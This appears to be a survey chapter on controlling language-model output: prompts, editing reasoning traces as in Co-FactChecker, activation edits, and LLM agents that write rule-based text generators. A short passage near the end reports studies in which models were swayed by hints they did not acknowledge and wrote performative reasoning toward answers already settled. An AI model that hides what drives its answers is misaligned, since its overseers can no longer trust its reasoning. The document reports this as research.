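Prompting works less well when a text must meet several exact requirements at once. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) compared 12 systems on the same data with the same measures. Ten were specialised systems for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. The other two were general models from 2023, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B, controlled by prompts.

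| Requirement | Llama 2, prompt without examples | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 90.7% | 92.6% (Prior CTG) |
| Topic | 55.6% | 84.3% (Prior CTG) |
| At least one of the keywords | 89.8% | 100% (C BART) |
| All the keywords | 27.6% | 100% (C BART) |
| Sentiment and topic together | 48.4% | 53.9% (Prior CTG) |

Llama 2 was nearly as good as a specialised system at producing a general tone, but it left out at least one keyword in most texts. C BART, a much smaller model trained only for the keyword task, included every keyword. However, its text was less fluent by an automatic measure, and it offers no control over sentiment or topic.

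Combining requirements is hard because each added one lowers the chance of meeting them all, even if it doesn't interfere with the others. In the test in the last row, Prior CTG got the sentiment right 85.5% of the time and the topic right 64.9% of the time. If the two were independent, it would get both right 55.5% of the time, close to the actual 53.9%.

The study also gives reason for caution about published scores. DExperts, a sentiment system, originally reported 95.4% on one of the datasets, but Lorandi and Belz measured 50.5%, about chance level. They averaged the results of three classifiers because different classifiers can give quite different results for the same texts. The steering comparisons mostly rely on a single language model as judge, and Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where AxBench's judge gave a concept score of 0 to text that was clearly on the topic.

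Models have improved greatly since Llama 2, and the leading ones now score close to the maximum on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. But they still struggle when such instructions accumulate over a conversation. On *ComplexIF* (2026), which spreads many requirements over several turns, models met only 37.5% of the individual requirements that a program could check. Only two models, both versions of Gemini, met more than half.

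They did much better on requirements that call for judgement, such as keeping to a persona, and met 90.6% of them. Even at that rate, a model given ten such requirements would meet all ten only 37% of the time, if the requirements were independent.

Length is a simple example of an exact requirement. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters became worse at estimating a text's length, and missed the requested length by more, as the text got longer. Larger models may do better, but a word processor counts 400 words without error.

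### Requests and settings

Prompting shows that people can control a text without access to the intermediate decisions. Gemma often includes "hooray" when asked, although nobody has found the point at which it selects the word. Prompts can also control qualities that few pipelines let people adjust. A person could reorder the facts about John in a pipeline, but could make the text more enthusiastic only if a developer had written rules for enthusiasm.

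Prompting doesn't offer a setting that fixes part of the text. If someone changes the template for basketball reports to cover four players instead of six, the program cannot write about the other two. A prompt that asks for four players makes such a report much more likely, and with a good model the difference may rarely matter. But the person still has to read the report to check, and when the model gets it wrong, the prompt contains no error to correct. The person can only rephrase the request, try again or edit the text by hand. An activation vector makes a fixed change to the model's internal numbers, but it too only influences the text, usually less precisely than a prompt does.

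Ordinary software can turn some requests into settings. A program can search for "hooray" or count the words and reject any text that fails, although a difficult combination of requirements may take many attempts. No program can check enthusiasm with the same certainty, because people disagree about what counts as enthusiastic. The best available method is probably to ask the model for enthusiasm and have a person read the result.

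The same approach works for local edits. If Anna wants one sentence of her summary to be more formal, she can ask a chatbot to rewrite it and leave the rest alone, then compare the two versions to check whether anything else changed. An editing program could instead send the model the whole summary but accept only a new version of that sentence, so the rest would stay exactly as she wrote it. The new sentence might still be too stiff or contradict the next one.

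## Fact-checking: experts who edit a model's written reasoning

When Anna asks a chatbot to rewrite a sentence, she can compare the two versions but can't see what led to the new one. Reasoning models show more of their work by writing a reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace goes through the problem step by step, with sentences such as "This quotation comes from a satirical site, so the claim is probably false". It looks much like the reasoning chain that Gehrmann found missing from deep learning models in 2020, and a person could correct it because it is written in ordinary words.

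Fact-checkers have good reasons to want to edit a model's written reasoning, since they often have to choose between close labels, such as "mostly true" and "mixture" on the website Snopes, and then explain the choice to readers. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an expert comments on a model's reasoning trace and a program edits the trace to match the comments.

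### From a comment to an edited trace

A search module first collects documents about the claim. A reasoning model then reads them and writes a reasoning trace, a label for the claim and a short explanation. In one of the researchers' examples, the trace relied on an inauthentic source and treated evidence of a ban on assault weapons as evidence of a ban on all guns, so the model rated the claim as true.

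The expert can change the trace only by writing comments, and a small language model called the editor turns each comment into one of three kinds of edit. The comments below are invented to fit the example.

| Expert's comment | Kind of edit | What happens to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| "This website isn't a real news source." | Remove | The editor deletes the step that relied on it |
| "An assault weapons ban is not a ban on all guns." | Modify | The editor rewrites the step that confused them |
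| "Quote both politicians exactly." | Guide | The editor adds an instruction at the end |

The program then deletes the old verdict and the marker that ended the reasoning. The model continues reasoning from the edited trace and reaches a new verdict, which the expert can comment on again. In the editable summariser of 2019, people and a model took turns in much the same way.

When an expert deletes a step from a model's written reasoning, the model keeps no hidden memory of it. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) explain in *Answer Engineering* that a language model's next word depends only on the text before it. Models do store earlier calculations to save time, but a program can redo these from the point of the edit. The model then continues exactly as if it had written the edited version itself. The faulty step can still affect the answer through later steps that relied on it, unless the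 editor changes those too.

Other systems let people change the reasoning more directly. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, display the reasoning trace as a hierarchy of topics that users can change. In a study with 16 people, users could quickly spot and interrupt faulty reasoning. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a public platform where users edit the trace themselves. They can edit only the previous round's reasoning, because later results might already depend on earlier reasoning.

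### The argument for editing over dialogue

An expert could also reply to the model in an ordinary chat. Sahnan and colleagues argue that this is worse in principle, because a conversation only ever grows. If the trace contains a faulty step *e*, the expert can write that *e* is wrong, but *e* stays in the context and can still influence the verdict. An edit can remove it. They express this as a theorem about the expected error of the verdict:

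lowest error through dialogue ≥ *L* + *β*  lowest error through editing ≤ *L*

Here *L* is the lowest possible error once *e* is deleted, and *β* is greater than zero. Longer or clearer comments can't close the gap, because adding a comment doesn't delete *e*.

The proof is short and depends mainly on the assumption that the error stays at least *β* above *L* as long as *e* is in the context and has any influence on the verdict. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because it rules out a model that, given the comment "ignore step 3, the site is fake", does as well as if step 3 had never existed. A second assumption limits how much information the model can take from a comment, but it applies equally to both methods and so doesn't favour editing.

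Sahnan and colleagues justify the main assumption on the grounds that reasoning models rarely retract what they have written. Experiments on other tasks suggest that they retract mistakes quite readily. The faulty step may also be missing from the conversation. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) report in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat formats for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models remove earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. The old verdict and explanation remain and could still mislead the model, but *e* remains only if they repeat it. The theorem covers only conversations that keep the trace.

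It also compares the best possible edit with the best possible conversation. A real editor can delete the wrong step.

### Simulated experts

Most of the evidence for Co-FactChecker comes from a simulated expert. Sahnan and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini the published fact-check for each claim and had it comment on the reasoning model's work for up to three rounds. They used 987 claims from four fact-checking websites and 172 claims from Snopes that were neither wholly true nor wholly false.

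In the table below, F1 combines how often a predicted label is right with the share of claims deserving that label that receive it. The trace score measures how well the reasoning matches the published fact-check. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and higher is better.

| System | F1, four websites | F1, Snopes | Trace score, four websites | Trace score, Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without an expert | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
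| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Dialogue, model told to edit its own trace | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Co-FactChecker | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Co-FactChecker, guidance only | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Co-FactChecker, removals and changes only | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Co-FactChecker chose better labels than the model did without an expert. Its lead over dialogue is only four points on each dataset, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Its lead in trace quality is larger, but that measure favours editing because the simulated expert takes its comments from the published fact-check, the editor writes them into the trace, and the score then compares the trace with the same fact-check. Dialogue also spreads its reasoning over several turns, and the score in the table covers only the last one. When the researchers had a language model summarise the traces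 from all the turns, dialogue scored 0.32 and 0.29.

The "guidance only" version tests the theorem most directly because it leaves every faulty step in place. It kept half of the lead over dialogue on the first dataset and three quarters on the second. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they barely suggest that deleting faulty steps is the main benefit. Continuing a single trace without the old verdict in view may matter just as much.

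The advantage of editing over dialogue also shrinks as the models get larger. On the Snopes claims, it was 8 points for a model with 14 billion parameters, 4 points at 32 billion and 2 points at 70 billion. This is probably because larger models follow comments better in a conversation.

Even the best F1 scores in the table are low, given that the simulated expert had read the correct verdict. Mistakes on rare labels can lower F1 sharply, but three rounds of well-informed comments often seem to have failed to produce the right label. A human expert who already knows the label would do better to set it directly and ask the model only for the explanation.

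### Real experts

Two people from leading fact-checking organisations and three researchers in automated fact-checking tried both methods. In each session, the participant worked on one of 14 claims and had three rounds of comments with each method. The participants preferred Co-FactChecker overall. They found its single trace easier to follow and more useful for later work, such as writing an article. They also preferred its reasoning and verdicts, though there were several ties and some cases where both methods performed badly. They rated the potential of such collaboration to speed up fact-checking at 3.3 out of 5.

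In dialogue, the model sometimes stopped addressing the claim and gave generic replies until the participant restated the task. In one Co-FactChecker session, the editor misinterpreted a comment and made the wrong edits, and the participant found it hard to correct the reasoning afterwards. Another participant needed a couple of rounds to realise that the system was revising the existing trace.

Both problems arise partly because the expert edits the trace through a language model. In John's pipeline, a person can swap two lines directly and see the result, whereas a Co-FactChecker user describes a change and the model determines what to alter. Sahnan and colleagues recommend letting users inspect the proposed edits, which would bring the system much closer to an editable plan.

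The study had few participants, and they all knew which method they were using, so it is better evidence of what using the system is like than of how good its verdicts are. Participants could also use only the documents the system had already found. When these were insufficient, the model speculated about the missing details and was hard to correct with either method.

### How often models undo an edit

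An edited trace is useful only if the model follows it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, changed it there and let the model continue eight times.

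The seven kinds of change included a harmless paraphrase, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the start of an unrelated train of thought. The researchers counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. In most cases, recovery was nearly perfect. When they inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into a puzzle about a two-digit number, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. The strongest models still got over 99% of answers right after the researchers inserted five wrong steps in succession, letting the models reason between them.

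Signs of doubt such as "Wait" seem to help. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After paraphrasing, which kept the meaning but removed much of the hesitation, the models continued in the same confident style and expressed doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts. Tidying up a trace could therefore make the later reasoning worse even if the facts stay the same.

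A model that recovers from a false step in its reasoning may also undo an expert's correction, if the correction conflicts with the documents or with what the model learned in training. But these problems each have one right answer that the models could find without help, and none of the changes concerned a free choice, such as whether to begin with John's birthplace. A model may well follow that kind of edit more reliably, because it contradicts nothing in the input.

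Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia studied a case where the model's first conclusion was often wrong. They asked a medical model with 8 billion parameters about invented patients with hearing loss. Some had sudden damage to the inner ear or hearing nerve, which calls for prompt steroid treatment, and others had a blockage, which does not. While the model wrote, a program checked its text for mistakes such as misreading a tuning-fork test. The program could replace a phrase, insert a required statement, or go back and try other continuations.

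The model recommended steroids for 25.1% of the patients who needed them when it used step-by-step reasoning alone, and for 83.5% with the full set of edits. Its accuracy on patients who didn't need steroids also rose, from 58.9% to 77.9%, so the edits did more than push every answer towards treatment. However, one rule added that the condition needed urgent treatment, which probably made the model more likely to recommend steroids.

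Reaching that level took an average of 17 interventions per patient. Replacing and inserting phrases without going back to try other continuations raised the figure only to 33.7%. In difficult cases the model returned to its early diagnosis after each correction. Editing can control the result, but it often takes more than one correction.

### Changing a fact after the conclusion

Mouseli and Moayedi tested how a finished reasoning trace affects a model's next action. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model write its reasoning for each. They then swapped the two traces and let the model issue its next command.

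With its own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With the trace written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost the same as when the file really was unlocked. The history in the prompt still showed that the file was locked, but this hardly affected the choice.

The researchers then made a much smaller edit, leaving the model's own trace in place and reversing only explicit statements about the file, such as "alpha.log is locked". When they asked Qwen3-8B directly about the lock, the odds in favour of "locked" fell on average from roughly 4,000 to 1 to about 12 to 1. The command to move the file also became about 67 times more probable, but its initial probability was so small that the model still didn't issue it. Across 337 edited traces from both models, the edit changed whether the model moved the file in only one case.

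One edited trace shows why. The edit changed alpha.log's status to unlocked, but it left unchanged the conclusion that the model should not touch the file and a plan that dealt only with a different file. The model followed that plan. The edit also missed some statements, such as those that called the file "it".

The same thing would happen in John's pipeline if someone struck out his birthplace after the program had written the sentences. The pipeline avoids the problem by rerunning the later stages. Co-FactChecker does something similar by deleting the verdict and having the model continue reasoning, but it can leave an intermediate conclusion in place if the expert's comment mentions only the fact behind it. Someone who edits a trace should therefore change the conclusions as well, or cut the trace at the faulty step and let the model rewrite the rest.

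Swapping the reasoning made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B in one kind of case, when the file's lock had changed since the start and the model had to work out the lock's current state. The swap still redirected Qwen3-8B in these cases.

Other experiments also give mixed evidence on whether the trace determines the result. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and compared 45,000 responses with and without them. The hints influenced the outputs, but the models did not acknowledge them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that in nine open models, the activations often indicated the final answer well before the trace reached it. The model then kept writing steps that looked like reasoning towards an answer that was already settled. An expert who corrects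 one of those later steps may not change the answer.

### A plan to obey and a text to weigh

The wording network that Moryossef and colleagues built for database facts receives only the plan for one sentence, so it has no other source for a version that someone has edited out. A reasoning model instead gives a verdict *y* the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

where *r* is the trace and *x* is everything else in the prompt. In Co-FactChecker, *x* includes the claim and all the documents. If an expert deletes an argument based on an unreliable website, the website is still there for the model to read, and nothing prevents it from making the same argument again. To rule that out, the expert would also have to remove the website from the documents.

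Mouseli and Moayedi show that a model can act against a correct written record. They switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and placed a correct table of every file's lock just before the command. A module that had to obey the table would never have tried to move or delete a locked file. Without the table, 49% of the model's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, and with the table 32% still did. When the model wrote its own reasoning instead, only 6% did. Unlike the table, the reasoning connected the facts about the locks to what the model should do next.

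A developer could make a trace more like a plan by giving a second model only the edited trace and asking it to write the verdict. *Deep Interaction* describes a partial version of this, in which the model receives only the user's question and the edited reasoning. The second model would still have general knowledge from training, and it might resolve a contradiction in the trace in an unexpected way, but it could not consult a document that the expert had rejected.

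### Editing a description of the activations

If the trace sometimes lags behind the model's internal state, a person might try to edit the state instead. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) did this with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into words and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same method to change a planned "rabbit" to "mouse".

Vitenko applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B as it solved math problems. At a break between two paragraphs of the trace, the description ends with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with either a doubtful one, containing "Wait, let me double-check that", or one that continued the solution. As in the rhyme experiment, a program converted the edit into a change in activations and added it at the break.

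The table shows how often the next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt after a single low-strength edit. Vitenko tested 200 breaks of each kind.

| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit to continue the solution | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

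Both edits worked in the intended direction, and random changes to the activations didn't have the same effect. But about two thirds of the paragraphs after a doubt edit still opened without doubt, and about three quarters of the "Wait" paragraphs remained after the edit meant to remove them.

Vitenko also averaged the edits from 35 breaks in one trace into a fixed direction and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems. The direction for continuing the solution shortened the model's output on school-level problems by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, it reduced accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested, perhaps because it removed useful checks along with unnecessary ones. The averaged doubt direction did not measurably increase doubt. Asking for a concise solution in the prompt shortened the output on school-level problems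 by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy.

Editing the trace is a simpler and more certain way to make the next paragraph begin with "Wait", because anyone can type the word there. Von Recum and colleagues did so after each of their changes to the logic problems. When the change was an unrelated train of thought early in the trace, the added word raised the models' recovery rate by about 20 percentage points. After the other early changes, it raised the rate by about 3 points or less.

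The swapped traces in the file experiment were also more effective than the edited descriptions, changing the models' actions almost as much as a real change to the lock did. The comparison is loose because an entire trace contains far more information than one edited sentence, and because Vitenko measured a way of reasoning rather than a final decision. It is also unclear how much the descriptions contribute, since Vitenko did not test whether two handwritten sentences that don't describe the model's state would produce an equally good direction.

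The descriptions can show a decision before it appears in the trace. The word "Wait" occurred in 43.6% of the descriptions taken just before a paragraph that began with it, compared with 1.7% of those taken before ordinary paragraphs. At that point the trace has nothing to edit yet, but a person relying on the descriptions would still miss the word more than half the time.

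## Language models that write a rule-based generator

After an expert deletes an argument from a model's reasoning, the model can make the same argument again, because the documents it was based on are still in the prompt. In a rule-based program, by contrast, if a developer removes the only rule that states birthplaces, no later text will state one. Writing the rules takes work, however, and Reiter describes such generators as expensive to build, though they give developers complete control.

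Mateusz Lango and Ondřej Dušek, of Charles University in Prague, used language models to write a rule-based text generator. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, five agents, each a language model with its own instructions, design, write, test and repair a Python program that turns database facts into text. The finished program runs on an ordinary processor and uses no neural network.

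### Five agents and 168 lines of code

The agents work from the WebNLG facts and never see the human-written texts.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Test Engineer | Lists the relations in the data and invents sets of facts until at least three tests cover each relation |
| Software Architect | Designs the program as a list of functions, which are named pieces of code with one job each |
| Software Engineer | Writes the functions one by one |
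| Evaluator | Runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each text states every fact and adds nothing |
| Code Analyst | Works out why tests failed, then sends single functions back to the Engineer or asks the Architect for a new design |

The loop stops when the program passes every test or after a set number of rounds, which was 10 for GPT-4.1 and 25 for three open models. Lango and Dušek ran it three times for each model and kept the program that passed the most tests. They made a separate program for each of 16 subject areas. Letting a model design the program seems to help. When they gave Qwen 2.5, one of the open models, a fixed design made by a person, the texts scored lower on all four automatic measures.

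The average program has 168 lines. It typically groups the facts by subject, attaches some of them to the subject as modifiers, builds a clause and refines it into a sentence. This invented fragment shows how that might work for John:

```
for fact in facts_about_john:
    if fact.relation == "birthPlace":
        modifiers.append("born in " + fact.object)
    if fact.relation == "employer":
        clause = "works for " + fact.object
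sentence = "John, " + ", ".join(modifiers) + ", " + clause + "."
```

The result is "John, born in London, works for IBM." Someone who prefers "is employed by" can change the fifth line, and every later text will use the new phrase.

An earlier version was simpler but harder to maintain. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had a language model write a short rule for each combination of relations. A fixed program split the input into combinations that had rules, applied the rules and joined the results. The model needed human-written texts to learn from, and the system could not handle subject areas outside its training data. Each rule was readable, but the system ended up with more than 113,000 of them, too many for anyone to read in full.

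### How good the texts are

Six experts in text generation checked 100 WebNLG texts from each of three systems. One was the set of programs written by GPT-4.1. The others were BART, a small pretrained network that the researchers had trained further on WebNLG, and Llama 3.3 70B, which they only prompted.

| Texts with at least one | BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination (an unsupported fact) | 40% | 5% | 0% |
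| Minor hallucination (such as a misspelt name) | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Omission | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Grammar error or awkward passage | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Repetition | 8% | 2% | 2% |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A language model that judged the whole test set found additions in 2.9% of the programs' texts.

The comparison with Llama also does not isolate the effect of writing a program, because a different model wrote the programs. GPT-4.1 itself got almost perfect ratings on the same kind of data when Osuji and colleagues prompted it directly. A fairer test is to compare Llama's direct answers with the texts produced by programs that Llama wrote. On the WebNLG test set, the judge found additions in 4.4% of the direct answers and 4.9% of the programs' texts, and omissions in 8.0% and 12.6%. It rated 75.2% of the direct answers as grammatical,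 against 63.5% of the programs' texts. Writing a program therefore did not improve Llama's texts, though it does provide code that a person can inspect.

The one exception was inputs with swapped names, which made the facts false. Llama's direct answers to these inputs contained additions 20.9% of the time, while texts from the programs it wrote contained them only 7.0% of the time. The handwritten program RDFpyrealb had a similar advantage in the GEM competition.

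GPT-4.1's programs also produced less grammatical text than prompted Llama on the unfamiliar test sets. On new factual data, the judge rated 73.0% of the programs' texts as grammatical, compared with 98.4% of Llama's. On the false facts, the figures were 51.7% and 81.8%. Part of the reason is that the dates in these data were in a different format, which caused some programs to fail with an error where a neural network would usually have produced a sentence, good or bad.

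The programs generated text for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on a CPU, while Llama took an hour and 46 minutes on a GPU.

### Tracing a word to its line

Lango and Dušek also tested control directly, which the studies of neural planners for database facts and basketball had not. They asked two software engineers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten, to study the code GPT-4.1 had written.

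In the first task, the engineers saw 25 inputs with the resulting texts. One word in each text was highlighted at random, and the engineers had to name the line of code that produced it. An answer was correct if deleting that line removed the word from the text. They were correct every time and took 9.6 seconds on average. By comparison, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to trace how a language model handled a prompt of a few dozen words.

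The second task used the texts in which the experts had found omissions. The engineers had to change the code so that the texts included the missing facts. They could run the program but not use an AI assistant. They fixed every omission, almost always within five minutes. A person then read the new texts and confirmed that nothing was missing.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of what Gehrmann thought people had lost. The engineers could find the cause of a particular word, change the code and get the intended text. But a word is probably the easiest thing to trace. Nobody asked the engineers to explain why one fact came before another, which might depend on several functions at once, or to reverse the order.

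The researchers also don't report whether the repairs changed any other texts. A repair could easily do so, since a rule applies wherever its conditions hold. A developer can check by running the old and new programs on the same inputs. Each program always gives the same output for a given input, so any difference comes from the edit.

Two engineers are too few to show how most developers would manage. The texts were short, and the experiment didn't cover content selection because the programs had to state every fact they received. A program handles only the relations it was written for, so a new relation needs a new rule. A generator for basketball reports would need far more code, and tracing a word through it could take much longer.

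Anna, the journalist, would have the further problem that editing a rule changes every text that uses it, when she wants to change only one summary. She may also not be able to program. To let her reorder the facts for a single text, a developer would have to add a screen for it, which is easy if the program stores the order as a list.

### Why learned code can keep its decisions separate

The Evaluator judges only finished texts. As in end-to-end training, nobody labels the right order of facts or the right sentence division, but the method produces a generator whose decisions a person can read and change.

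One reason is that the agents build the program by rewriting code rather than by gradient descent, which favours blends over hard choices. The Software Engineer rewrites a whole function and the Evaluator reruns the tests, so a rule can switch outright from "employer first" to "birthplace first". The agents themselves learned by gradient descent, but they learned to write code, which consists of discrete statements.

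Code also makes it easier to see which part does which job. The tests alone wouldn't stop a function called *order_facts* from also dropping a fact, just as nothing stopped the *find* module in Subramanian and colleagues' picture network from doing some of the filtering. But the Architect specifies what each function should do, and the Engineer was trained on human code, in which a function's name usually describes what it does. If a function does something else, a person can find that out by reading its code.

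*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) similarly argues that in data analysis, when a model writes source code instead of results, the code is the explanation. It also describes the execution of validated code as free of hallucinations, which is too strong a claim for text generation. If a rule turns "club" into "plays for", the program will say without support that every coach in the data plays for a club. But correcting that one rule fixes all those texts.

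Having a model write code once can also save money. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models write code for business workflows. In their function-calling test, this approach used fewer tokens in total after about 17 transactions than calling a model for each one.

### Code for the facts, a network for the wording

Other developers keep the decisions in code but use a neural network to write the sentences, because rules are worst at fluent wording. Reiter (2022) gives an early example. A template produced "It is a direct flight. The ticket costs $78." and the language model T5 rewrote this as "It's a direct flight and costs $78."

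Cheng, Han and Sun (2026), in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, describe a more elaborate version from the sleep-technology company Eight Sleep. Code compares each of a user's measurements with a baseline, picks the one to report and allows an explanation such as alcohol only if there is logged evidence for it. The code then puts the selected facts into a prompt, so the language model only has to write the message. On one night, the code picked heart rate variability, which had dropped 17%, from 41.3 to 34.2 milliseconds.

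The researchers then handed one coded step at a time to a language model. The table gives averages for six models on 280 nights of data from 20 users.

| Step done by a language model, besides the wording | Wrong or unsupported numbers | Measurement chosen against the rule | Unsupported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Comparing measurements | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
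| Choosing the measurement | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Checking explanations | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Preparing the prompt | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| All of them in one prompt with examples | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |

The first row shows that the text followed the code's choice of measurement on every night, with every model. A developer who changed the selection rule could therefore expect the messages to change accordingly.

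The middle column needs some caution, because the code defines the right answer and so can't get it wrong. A model that disagreed with the code might even have chosen something more useful to the sleeper. But the models had the same rule in their prompts and still broke it about two thirds of the time. All six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, failed at similar rates, so the written rule was probably hard to apply. Newer models might follow it better.

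Code can also set how strongly a text states a claim, which the older plans for database facts left to the network. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, generate reports on brain scans and clinical trials. Their program first writes a ledger of claims, each with its evidence, numbers, direction (such as an increase or a decrease) and permitted strength of language. In one dataset, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 did after the analysis accounted for body mass index. The ledger links the two numbers and forbids the phrase "independent obesity effect". Code prints the numbers, and a language model writes the connecting sentences.

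With a ledger, repeated runs on the brain data gave reports whose numbers overlapped by 98.5%. The overlap was 32.3% when the model wrote freely. It was 61.1% when the model filled in a template, because it still chose which findings went into the slots. Overlap doesn't measure accuracy, so people also checked 120 reports on clinical trials from each system. The free reports reversed the direction of a result 14 times and the template reports 17 times. The ledger reports never did, although four left the direction unclear. Fan and colleagues had put the correct direction into the ledger beforehand, so the check shows that the text keeps a decision but doesn't test whether the decision is right. They did not have people edit the ledger.

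A stricter division of work leaves all the wording to rules. The rules in *Symbolic Informalization* generate many correct phrasings of the same mathematics, so a language model that only picks the best one can't add anything false. But the model then has less freedom to make the text read well, and somebody has to write rules for all the phrasings.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system in which a neural network estimates age from dental images and rules based on experts' requirements generate the report. The rules make the wording predictable but give no control over the estimate.

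### Editing rules in ordinary language

A language model may let people who can't program change a system's rules. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool for exploring legal-style arguments, in which a symbolic engine determines what follows from the facts and rules. A user can describe a new rule in plain English, and a model translates it into formal notation. The tool shows the user the exact translation and applies nothing automatically. Once the rule is applied, the engine treats it like any handwritten one.

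This avoids a problem that fact-checkers had with Co-FactChecker, where a language model misread a comment and changed the reasoning before the expert could stop it. But users need to understand the formal rule well enough to notice a bad translation.

### Use in practice

Practitioners recommended this division of labour early on. Reiter (2023) reported that everyone he had recently asked, in universities and companies, advised doing the analysis outside the language model and then giving it the results. Abstract Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation has been developing since 2020, goes further and also uses code for the wording. It turns structured data into text with a library of functions that volunteers edit collaboratively (The Signpost, 2026).

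There is less evidence about how widely people use the newer hybrids. The Eight Sleep study used real customers' data but doesn't report whether customers received the messages. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) list thirteen ways to combine language models with rules in *Hybrid AI Patterns*. They added one, "Model Selects, Rules Write", after seeing it repeatedly in hackathon entries. In that design, the model chooses passages and writes the text around the values, while rules insert the passages and values word for word. In some of their measurements, a language model alone did as well as a hybrid or better, so they advise developers to ask first whether they need the rules.
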